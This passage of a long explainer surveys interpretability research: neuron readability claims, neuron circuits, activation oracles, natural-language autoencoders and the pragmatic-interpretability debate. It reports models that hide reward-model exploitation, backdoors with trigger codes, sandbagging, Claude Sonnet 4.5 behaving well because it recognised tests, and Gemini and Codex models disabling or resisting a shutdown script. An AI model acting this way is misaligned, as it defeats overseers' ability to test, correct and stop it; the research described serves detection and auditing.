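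In a harsher test, Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. The ten neurons came to detect broader categories of shapes, not the arbitrary mixtures that would be expected if a shortage of neurons causes superposition. One neuron for curves and rings replaced about ten detectors of curves at particular angles, and two neurons for circles covered several kinds of circle that had previously been detected separately. According to 雷峰网, he also found that the features of a sparse autoencoder responded to several times as broad a range of inputs as the network's own neurons.

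The squeezed layer may be an easy case for his view because it represents curves and circles, which are common in photographs. In the toy models, networks stored features in superposition only when the features were rare. Otherwise, they kept the most important features and dropped the rest. A similar experiment on a layer that represents rare concepts would be a harder test.

### Recursive generalization

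Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to a process he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron's range extends from one thing to something related, then to something related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last steps would call the neuron polysemantic.

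The idea first appeared in a paper that Cammarata worked on in 2021, before he had watched neurons develop during training. He has since retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the least readable neurons he could find. These neurons also extended step by step into neighbouring territory.

However, almost any two things can be related by a long enough chain. 雷峰网 illustrates the process with a neuron for rapeseed flowers that extends to other yellow things, then to round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. It's easy to invent such a chain afterwards for an arbitrary mixture. Watching the steps occur in order is better evidence, but Cammarata describes only a few cases. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by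 MIT Technology Review.

### Neuron poles and the estimates for Qwen3-32B

In newer models whose neurons have two reading rows, a gate row g and a second row u, the activation is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where SiLU is the activation function. Suppose the gate reading is 3, which SiLU turns into about 2.9. If the second reading is 2, the activation is about 5.7, and the neuron adds 5.7 times its writing weights to the residual stream. If the second reading is −2, the neuron adds −5.7 times the same weights, which pushes the stream in exactly the opposite direction. If the gate reading is −4, SiLU gives about −0.07, and the neuron has almost no effect in either case.

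Each sign of the activation is called a pole, and Cammarata counts the two poles separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, his team estimated that:

- about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small, related offshoots
- about 7% have two related jobs
- about 2–4% are not yet understood.

The team found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, and in models with and without experts.

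Counting poles gives a more favourable figure than counting neurons. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles have one main job in only 81% of neurons. Even those neurons may do two different jobs, one at each pole. Counting poles separately is reasonable because they write opposite directions, which later layers can distinguish. But Goodfire's parameter decomposition team treated the same kind of split in its subcomponents as a fault.

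Cammarata says the percentages depend on where researchers set their thresholds. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so researchers who include weak activations will find several related functions instead of one. The count also depends on the layer and on whether researchers treat closely related idioms in two languages as one thing or two.

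Tools can also make a neuron look less coherent than it is. One tool listed unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron because it checked only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next. Cammarata examined small samples more closely and found that, among strong activations, about 97% of the cases were not arbitrary mixtures. He kept an overall figure in the essay because early reviewers wanted one, but he warns against treating it as precise. DeepTech深科技 adds that the new figures can't be compared directly with the 1.7% from 2023, because the models, tools and criteria all differed.

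Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that Cammarata's claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). A pole with one main job and several offshoots counts towards the 90%, but someone who knew only the main job would fail to predict many of its weaker activations. How serious this problem is depends on how much the weaker activations contribute to the model's output.

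### Transluce's descriptions and circuits

Other researchers had returned to studying neurons before Cammarata did. In 2024, the nonprofit lab Transluce published automatically generated descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with about 459,000 neurons.

A description of the texts that activate a neuron can miss what the neuron does in response. Shone and Dunlap describe a Llama neuron that promotes the word "John" in two prompts with little in common, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of the neuron doesn't mention John.

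Transluce researchers Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) later estimated, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, how much each neuron influences an answer. They did this by multiplying the neuron's activation by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes. A neuron with an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.2 has an estimated influence of 0.6. The calculation takes little compute because one backward pass through the network gives all the neurons' gradients. The result is approximate because the gradient may itself change as the activation does. The researchers used a variant called relevance patching, which adjusts the gradients to reduce such errors.

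Arora and colleagues tested the method on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" rather than "is" after a plural subject. About a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's choice. According to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), these neuron circuits were comparable in size and faithfulness to circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. They also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found small groups of neurons for intermediate steps, such as going from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by steering those neurons.

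These results undermine one argument for helper networks, that a circuit made of neurons must be far larger than one made of features. Overlap between neurons and features may partly explain the results, since *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features closely match single neurons. But a small circuit isn't necessarily readable, because each of its hundred neurons could still be hard to interpret.

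### Which activations matter

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published a technical companion to the essay. They considered three ways neurons could be the wrong parts to study. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role. They might activate strongly on inputs too varied for a short description to cover. Or their descriptions might be too vague to predict when and how strongly the neurons activate.

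*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested these possibilities on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters that sends each token to a few of its experts. In each layer, for each token, the researchers first kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This removed 92.2% of the activations and raised the loss by 2.9%.

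The 92.2% excludes the shared expert in each layer, which processes every token and which the researchers left untouched. The result means that someone explaining one prediction can ignore most of the activations in the chosen experts while losing little accuracy. It doesn't mean that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons, because a neuron that is weak on one token may be among the strongest on the next. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which partly resolves the worry about weak offshoots.

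The researchers call the effect on the model's capabilities modest, but a small rise in loss can correspond to a large share of a model's training compute. For the 67-million-parameter model described earlier, a 2.9% rise would take the loss from 2.71 to 2.79. Judging by the parameter decomposition results, that rise corresponds to between 26.9% and 82.4% of the pretraining compute. The share could be quite different for Qwen.

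The sparsity figures all come from one model, although inneratom-ai has since run a similar test on 23 models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether the techniques would work on those laboratories' commercial models, whose architectures are not public.

### Grouping circuits into modes

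Tigges and colleagues investigated the purpose of a neuron's strong activations by tracing which earlier neurons drove an activation and which later neurons were affected by it. They call each such trace a subcircuit. They grouped similar subcircuits into modes, each representing one role the neuron plays.

A neuron might be active on both recipes and chemistry instructions. If neurons for quantities activate it in both cases, and neurons for units of measurement receive its output in both, the two kinds of text belong to one mode. If the neuron has different neighbours on chemistry instructions, it has two modes. Because the test depends on what the neuron does in the network, a researcher doesn't have to decide whether recipes and chemistry are the same concept.

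Most of the neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but say that these neurons have few modes and that the team's methods can identify them.

Using modes avoids some of the arbitrary choices in counting jobs, but not all. Researchers still have to decide how similar two subcircuits must be to belong to the same mode, and a stricter standard would produce more modes. They also need to understand the neighbouring neurons before they can describe a mode.

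### Testing the descriptions

AI agents wrote the neuron descriptions. In 2023, GPT-4 mainly summarised texts that activated a neuron. According to DeepTech深科技, an agent can also propose a hypothesis, check it against the neuron's connections, design new experiments and search for counterexamples. Tigges and colleagues then measured what other models could do with the descriptions.

In the detection test, a judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts. Random texts are easy to rule out because they are unlikely to have anything to do with Colorado. A judge given the description "US states" might do just as well, even if the neuron never responded to Utah.

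A highly accurate judge can also raise many false alarms. Suppose a neuron is active in 10 of every 1,000 passages, and the judge misclassifies 5% of the active passages and 5% of the inactive ones. It would correctly flag nine or ten passages and wrongly flag about 50, so only about one in six flagged passages would activate the neuron.

Cammarata's essay includes a harder test on 200 randomly chosen neurons. Agents used the description of each neuron to write new texts that should activate it and texts with a similar meaning that should not. For the descriptions that the researchers could evaluate, 76% of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the others. The descriptions therefore capture real distinctions between similar texts, though they still fail on a substantial minority of texts.

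The simulation test is more demanding, because a model has to use the description to estimate the neuron's activation on each token. Tigges and colleagues switched the neuron off, which makes the language model's predictions worse, and then put the simulated activations in its place. The simulations undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. If switching off a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that could be undone, a score of 73% would mean that the simulation undid about 0.006. The score applies to strong activations, which are the easiest to describe.

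Models also used the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. In the version that DeepTech深科技 describes, the agent writing the texts had no access to the neuron's weights or activations, so it couldn't use them to search for texts that worked. A description that passes this test has captured what activates the neuron most strongly. It may still be wrong about weaker activations, as with Anthropic's Arabic feature, which was far more specific when strongly active than when barely active.

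### From single neurons to a whole network

Cammarata expects the work to get easier as it proceeds, because neurons that researchers already understand help explain the ones connected to them. His team has used agents to examine up to 100,000 attribution graphs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks between OpenAI and Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

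*Media Monitor* reports that Nanda found the work interesting but thought it did little to change the overall state of the field. It also reports that Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Both could be right even if most neurons are readable. After the ablation in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 320 expert neurons per layer were still active on every token. An explanation of the output would have to show how these neurons work together and account for attention, which descriptions of neurons leave out.

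Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far. He told MIT Technology Review that his findings are not a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. If a network represents a concept only through a combination of neurons, a researcher could describe every neuron correctly and still miss that concept.

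## The view that language models should do the reading

Even if every neuron were readable, there would be too many for people to read. At five minutes each, one person would need about 19 working years to read the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model by current standards. The 12 million live features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary would take about 500 working years at the same rate. Some researchers therefore want language models to read the network and describe what they find in words.

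The modest version of this idea uses a language model only to label parts that another method has found. The more ambitious version trains a model to turn a network's internal numbers directly into a description, without first deciding what the parts are. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) calls this "end-to-end interpretability".

### Labelling parts that another method has found

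OpenAI's 2023 neuron project set the pattern for automated labelling. GPT-4 read texts marked with a neuron's activations and wrote an explanation of the neuron. A simulator model, given the explanation but not the activations, then estimated them. The explanation's score was the correlation between the estimated and real activations.

Suppose a neuron has activations of 8, 0, 0 and 2 on the tokens "Denver", "and", "Utah" and "skiing". The simulator might estimate 10, 0, 0 and 0 from the explanation "Colorado", which has a correlation of 0.97 with the real activations. It might estimate 10, 0, 10 and 0 from "places in the US", which has a correlation of 0.46. The vaguer explanation scores lower only because the text happens to mention Utah.

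Research agents like those that wrote Goodfire's neuron descriptions can look for such cases themselves. An agent studying this neuron might start with the hypothesis "Colorado" and list rivals such as "ski resorts". It would then write texts for which the hypotheses predict different activations, perhaps one about skiing in Austria and one about farming in eastern Colorado, run the model on both, and revise its description.

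An agent that labels parts of a network depends on the method that found those parts, however good the agent's experiments are. If a dictionary has no feature for a London borough, no label will mention that borough.

### Answering questions about activations

LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, answers questions about a model's activations without using a list of parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the training data as triplets of activations, a question and an answer. A language model writes a prompt that gives the target model some attribute, such as talking like a pirate. It also writes a question about that attribute and the correct answer. Researchers run the prompt through the target model and record the activations. They then fine-tune another model, usually a copy of the target, to answer the question from the activations alone.

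Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such readers on a wider range of tasks. The input to an activation oracle is a question preceded by placeholder tokens, one for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add an activation v from the target model to the oracle's own residual stream h at the placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The formula scales v to the same length as h. If h has length 10 and v is (3, 4), which has length 5, the oracle's stream changes by (6, 8).

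The training set had about a million examples. Besides the LatentQA questions, it included yes-or-no questions such as whether a film review is positive. In about 600,000 examples, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones that produced the activations. This task needs no labels because any text already contains the answers.

In the main tests, the oracle had to report information that was not in the prompt. One test used 20 copies of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle had never received activations from a fine-tuned model, but it named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a test with concealed instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. In two of the three tests of this kind, oracles matched or beat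 the best method that didn't look inside the model, which was to have the model complete a sentence such as "The secret is…".

### Natural-language autoencoders

Training LatentQA requires questions whose answers researchers already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, developed at Anthropic, that can be trained without such questions. It uses two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of a token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone. Together they work like a sparse autoencoder with a passage of text in the middle instead of a list of features.

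Without preparation the verbalizer writes nonsense, so the team first trained both copies on summaries that another Claude model had written of the texts behind the activations. They then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's outputs more likely if they earn a high reward. If the reconstructor turns a description of the activation h into ĥ, the basic reward is

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

so the verbalizer learns to write descriptions that the reconstructor can use. The reconstructor learns to reduce the same error. After the summaries alone, the reconstructions accounted for 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and after full training for 60–80%.

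The reward does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To check for this, the team paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The reconstructor also lets researchers test a description by editing it. According to the descriptions, Claude Opus 4.6's activations already represented the rhyme "rabbit" at the end of the first line of a couplet. Anthropic had found the same in an earlier Claude model using attribution graphs. The researchers changed rabbits to mice in the description, turned both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The new rhyme then appeared about half the time. This edit might only have promoted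 the word "mouse", so another experiment avoided naming the desired output. A user asked for an odd number, but a formula in the model's instructions rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions made odd numbers more common, but the original behaviour was fragile and didn't seem to occur in the public version of the model.

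The main practical test was an audit of a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic had trained this model on documents about an invented Oxford study of biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. AI agents had to discover that the model represented its odd habits as ways to exploit reward-model errors. Agents with a natural-language autoencoder could do this without seeing any of the model's training data, but sparse autoencoder features didn't reliably help.

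The team had built the reader from the altered model, so the reader's weights already held traces of the invented study. Its reports could have come from those weights instead of the activations. But reports from readers trained at a later layer didn't mention reward models, which suggests that the activations mattered. The distinction is less important for an auditor, since the knowledge was in the altered model either way.

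### Models that describe their own fine-tuning

Activation readers describe a model's state at particular points in a text, while other readers describe what fine-tuning has changed in a model. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 4,760 versions of a model, each of which brought up its own topic only when a message began with a secret code. They then trained a single LoRA adapter on 4,660 of these versions so that each version, with the adapter added, would correctly answer "What topic were you trained on?"

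On the remaining 100 versions of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, answers with the adapter averaged 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic. When asked directly, without the adapter, the versions scored 1.21. The adapter runs inside the changed model rather than receiving the weights as a list of numbers, and Goel and colleagues don't know whether it responds mainly to the weights or to the activations they produce.

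Adapters trained to report the secret codes got none of 100 right on any of the five models tested. Goel and colleagues compare this to a program that scrambles a password and checks it against a stored scrambled version. Anyone reading the program can see what happens when the password is correct, but not what the password is. The method also transferred badly. An adapter trained on favourite topics scored 1.25 on models fine-tuned on news stories, while one trained for news scored 4.22.

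More varied training and larger models helped. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter on versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with several kinds of implanted behaviour, then added a stage that rewarded accurate reports over invented ones. They tested it on 56 models that had learned to deny their hidden behaviours. An agent using the adapter had ten guesses per model, and at least one was correct 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

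Shenoy and colleagues also used a Llama version of the model that exploits reward-model biases. The adapter revealed 16 of its 52 biased behaviours but never the aim that connected them. In its own audit, the natural-language autoencoder helped agents find the underlying aim but did not help them find significantly more of the individual behaviours.

### Using the weights as input

Few systems take the weights themselves as input. One difficulty is that different weights can have the same effect. For example, a LoRA adapter stores its change to a weight matrix as the product of two smaller matrices, and doubling one while halving the other leaves the product the same. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) converts each adapter to a standard form before passing it to a transformer. The system can classify adapters, predict their performance and search for them, but it doesn't describe them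 in words.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, turns weights into a page of text for a language model to read. A script subtracts the weights of a Gemma model with 270 million parameters from those of a fine-tuned version, calculates which tokens the difference affects most, and lists them in two tables. The language model reads the tables along with a statement of what the fine-tuning was for, and looks for anything suspicious that the statement doesn't cover.

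Some of the fine-tuned versions had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase activates. When triggered, they wrote code that contacted an address ending in "invalid" instead of "test". For one such version, a row of the page showed that the change from fine-tuning promoted "invalid" where the model was about to write "test", and that this happened in none of 22 harmless versions. The reader flagged 40 of 47 backdoored versions and 7 of 320 harmless ones. When Bulut deleted the revealing rows, the reader flagged none of the 47, so its verdicts depended on the evidence in the page.

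The language model may have added little, since a short script that searched the page for such rows did about as well, and the difference could be due to chance. The language model also caught 46 of the 47 when it read a comparison of the two models' outputs on six tasks instead of the weight page. The page revealed none of 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters.

*From LoRA to Language* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in adapters trained on text-based household tasks. Most of the command words used in the tasks ranked first somewhere in every adapter, so a high rank didn't show what was special about any one adapter.

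### Telling a reading from a guess

The main objection to all these readers is that a language model can state what is plausible instead of what the network encodes. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether readers needed the activations at all. On questions such as which currency a country uses, a LatentQA-trained reader and an ordinary copy of the same Llama model that saw only the text were each right 64% of the time. With a Ministral model, the text-only copy was right 68% of the time and the reader 61%. The reader might just be recovering the text from the activations and answering from its own knowledge.

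To separate the target model's knowledge from the reader's, Li and colleagues taught the target invented facts about invented people, such as their countries and favourite foods. The prompts gave only a person's name. The reader, which had never seen the facts, got 0% right in all six categories. The researchers then taught such facts to the reader but not to the target. The reader gave the answers it had learned 12–45% of the time, depending on the category. A faithful reader would have scored zero, since the target's activations could not contain the facts.

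The 0% result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the facts may have been hard to find in the activations. In a related test with at most ten possible answers per category, a linear probe (a simple formula fitted to the activations) was right only 18–38% of the time. The reversed experiment doesn't have this problem, and shows directly that a reader can produce answers from its own knowledge as if they came from the target.

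Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the test, which randomly assigned real foods and sports to invented people. For open models, oracle training raised accuracy from about 5% to 14%, and an oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. Broadly trained oracles therefore recover some facts absent from the prompt, although most of their answers were wrong.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried to vary a model's internal state while keeping the words the same. They gave a Qwen model problems that were either complete or missing an essential fact, inserted identical phrases into its reasoning, and gave the oracle the activations for those phrases. When asked whether information was missing, the oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases, and it never identified the missing fact. The activations at those phrases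 may not have encoded that a fact was missing, but the oracle also reported missing information in 59% of the complete problems. In another test, 49.4% of its answers were too generic to be useful. Some answers were specific but wrong, such as one that described arrangements of the letters in "BANANA" when the problem was about arranging plates.

### What better training and questioning can fix

Bauer and colleagues, whose team also includes Nanda, replied that part of the problem is how researchers question the oracles. Oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. On one test of whether a model was deferring to its user's opinion, an oracle's answers were right only half the time. But when the team measured how strongly the oracle leaned towards "Yes", a random case of deference ranked above a random case without it 83% of the time. This doesn't account for all the poor results,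 because Jakkli and colleagues had used the same ranking measure on their own test of deference, and their oracle reached only 55–60%, where 50% is chance.

Bauer and colleagues also wrote better training questions. A language model splits a target model's written reasoning in two and asks about the second part. It chooses questions that the text of the first part doesn't answer but the activations from that part might. These questions and other changes, such as supplying activations from five layers, raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The oracles still often invented details.

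One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight responses agree. On the secret-word test, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases still had an answer. But a consistent error would pass the filter. The oracle that Jakkli and colleagues tested predicted "the number 10" for arithmetic problems with answers as different as 138 and −8,369.

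Natural-language autoencoders also produce false details. Given a text about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more often true. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. These checks also cover only claims about the text, since claims about what the model is thinking can't be checked against it.

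Models used to read fine-tuning have no relevant text to paraphrase, but their reports can still be guesses. The adapter from Shenoy and colleagues produced reports of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses from two models that had this behavior, and in 15.8% of responses from similar models that didn't.

A reader can also miss a behaviour because the model it learned from already had it. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues trained oracles on models with a fixation, such as Italian food or military submarines. Each oracle rarely reported the fixation of the model it had learned from, but could detect the other one. They suggest that an oracle learns to ignore whatever is present throughout its training, because no correct answer depends on it. Shenoy and colleagues found a milder effect. Their adapter reported two behaviours in 22–26% of responses when they were new, but in only 8–10%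 when the model had them before the adapter's training began. This matters for commercial models, whose unwanted behaviour may date from early training, leaving no version without it for a reader to learn from.

### Concepts without mechanisms

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that oracles offer a simple way to ask questions but don't provide an understanding of mechanisms. An oracle may output that the secret word is "moon", but not which weights store the word or how the model avoids outputting it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise can't tell which part of an activation led to a description, and their reader doesn't show the steps a model takes to compute its answer.

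In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The reader's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. To find out how that led to the reply, the researchers built an attribution graph from sparse autoencoder features. The graph showed that the model attended to both numbers when it replied, but more strongly to its own answer. The descriptions gave the researchers a hypothesis in plain language, but they still needed the network's parts to test it.

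## The case against aiming for full reverse-engineering

Every approach described so far leaves part of the network unexplained. Some researchers treat these gaps as unfinished work. Others have concluded that a complete account of a large network is out of reach or not worth pursuing.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped aiming for a complete account of neural networks and adopted "pragmatic interpretability" instead. The team's priority is to make sure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, turns out well. The team thinks it can contribute more by solving specific problems than by trying to explain whole networks.

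### How a pragmatic project works

A project starts from a long-term goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when someone is testing them. Researchers can't yet study the future models they worry about, so they choose a proxy task, a measurable problem in a current model whose solution would count as progress. They try the simplest methods first, such as rewording the prompt, steering, or reading the model's written reasoning, and turn to complicated methods only when these fail.

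A proxy task can test understanding. In one experiment that Nanda and colleagues cite, researchers fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and investigators who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. Because the researchers knew the answer, they could judge the attempts. But the investigators also had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some succeeded largely by searching text.

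Nanda and colleagues' main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They did this without understanding in any detail how the model recognised a test. The direction may also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it may have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda and colleagues doubt this but think it is important to check.

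In another case, the DeepMind team investigated a model's behaviour without looking inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that would shut down before the model had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it not to resist. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused, since it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. The organisation Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation may not extend to other models.

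### Why the team changed course

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody could tell how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. Testing the autoencoders on practical tasks was more informative, and they did poorly on several.

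Nanda and colleagues also list obstacles to a complete account:

- The reconstruction error shows no sign of disappearing. Larger dictionaries find new concepts in what smaller ones left over, which suggests that the error isn't only interference from superposition.
- Superposition can spread a feature across several layers.
- Networks repair themselves. If researchers switch off one part, others may compensate, so the change in the output doesn't reveal what the part was doing.
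- Models now reason at length, use tools and hold long conversations. An explanation of one predicted token covers only a tiny part of such behaviour.
- Networks designed to be readable from the start are still too expensive to compete with leading models.

A model's knowledge also seems hard to locate in any one part. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) reports that researchers can have strong evidence that one part of a model stores a concept, but still change the model's knowledge of it by altering another part.

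Meanwhile, models had begun to show behaviour that was more relevant to safety, such as recognising when they were being tested and cheating on tasks. Researchers had also become better at implanting such behaviour, which lets them test their methods against a known answer.

The team still uses autoencoders to find things nobody thought to look for, such as features for whether a model can recall facts about a person. When researchers already know what they are looking for, the team thinks a dataset built for that purpose works better. It also allows open-ended exploration, but tries to find out within about two weeks whether an idea is working, and then looks for a task that can confirm it. It calls complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and would judge that work by its results on tasks.

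### Does understanding have to prove useful along the way?

One reader of the announcement objected that important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for using them. Newton and Darwin, the reader argued, could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Nanda and colleagues accept that open-ended research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and members of their team disagree about how much of it there should be. But they think researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it.

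*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* instead criticises how the pragmatic approach judges research on a model's internals. This research takes more resources than methods that ignore the internals, but the approach judges both by the same results. According to this critique, only work that beats the simpler methods survives, whether or not it produces understanding. In the shutdown study, for example, the team answered its question about Gemini's behaviour without learning anything about the model's parameters.

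Simple methods also depend on someone knowing which concept to look for. A pair of contrasting prompts can isolate a model's awareness of being tested, but nobody can write such a pair for a concept that people don't have. Sharkey and colleagues consider reverse-engineering necessary because AI systems and people represent the world differently.

How complete an explanation must be depends on its purpose. In a comment on sparse autoencoders, Anthropic researcher Sam Marks says many people had hoped the method would lead to "enumerative safety", a plan that requires an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model's computation. Marks doubts that such an account would be much more useful than an approximate one. He expects that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough versions should be useful already.

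A rough account of a model can give researchers a warning, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it can't guarantee that the model is safe. If researchers have found nothing dangerous in 99% of a network, the remaining 1% could still contain a backdoor. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes an interview in which Nanda concludes that there is no realistic prospect of understanding enough to offer "robust guarantees". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been more hopeful, writing of a "tantalizing possibility" that researchers could understand the inner workings of AI systems before those systems become overwhelmingly powerful.

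### The argument from complexity

A deeper objection is that a large network may have no description that is both short and faithful. Nanda and colleagues suspect that networks contain some readable structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. They think interpretability research has had its successes with the readable part and made little progress on the rest.

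AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* compares the size of a model with the size of an explanation that a person could keep in mind. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while such an explanation might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If such a short explanation existed, the model itself could perhaps be much simpler.

Memorised facts are hard to compress. If a network has memorised the birthdays of a million people, the full list takes about 8.5 million bits, or roughly a megabyte, because picking out one of 365 days takes about 8.5 bits. No rule can shorten the list much, because the dates are close to arbitrary. "The network uses the name to look up a stored date" may be a correct description of the mechanism, but it can't be used to predict anyone's birthday. Irregular verbs, idioms and street names pose the same problem.

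Goodfire's short description of its small language model recovered only about 12% of the pretraining compute. The missing performance could come from a long tail of exceptions that the description omits, but an imperfect method would leave a similar gap even if the network had a simple structure.

Larger models also seem to need longer explanations. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep active on each token to prevent their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models got larger, but the number rose about twentyfold. The number needed for one prediction still grew more slowly than the parameter count, which rose 100-fold from the smallest model to the largest.

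### What Hilton's 0.01% might count

Jacob Hilton's estimate that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models is the bleakest figure in this debate. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports it along with Hilton's complaint that Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. The article doesn't specify what the percentage counts, and the answer matters a great deal:

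- If it counts weights, 0.01% of Kimi K3.1 Pro would be 280 million. That is about four times as many as in the small model that Goodfire took apart, and nobody has fully explained even that one.
- If it counts neurons with a roughly correct description, the estimate is far too low, provided that Goodfire's audits of models such as Qwen3-32B are right and apply to the top models too.
- If it counts performance, the 10% of pretraining compute that OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary recovered is far higher, but reconstructing activations doesn't explain how the model produced or used them.

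Without a unit, the figure is better read as an expert's judgement that almost everything remains unexplained than as a measurement.

### Could AI agents handle a very long explanation?

Those who still aim for full understanding can reply that a complete account doesn't have to be short, because people could consult it like an encyclopedia. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire points out that researchers have complete access to a model's weights, activations and attention patterns. This makes networks easier to study than brains, but it doesn't show that what they contain is simple. A list of a million birthdays is also fully visible, yet no simple rule generates it.

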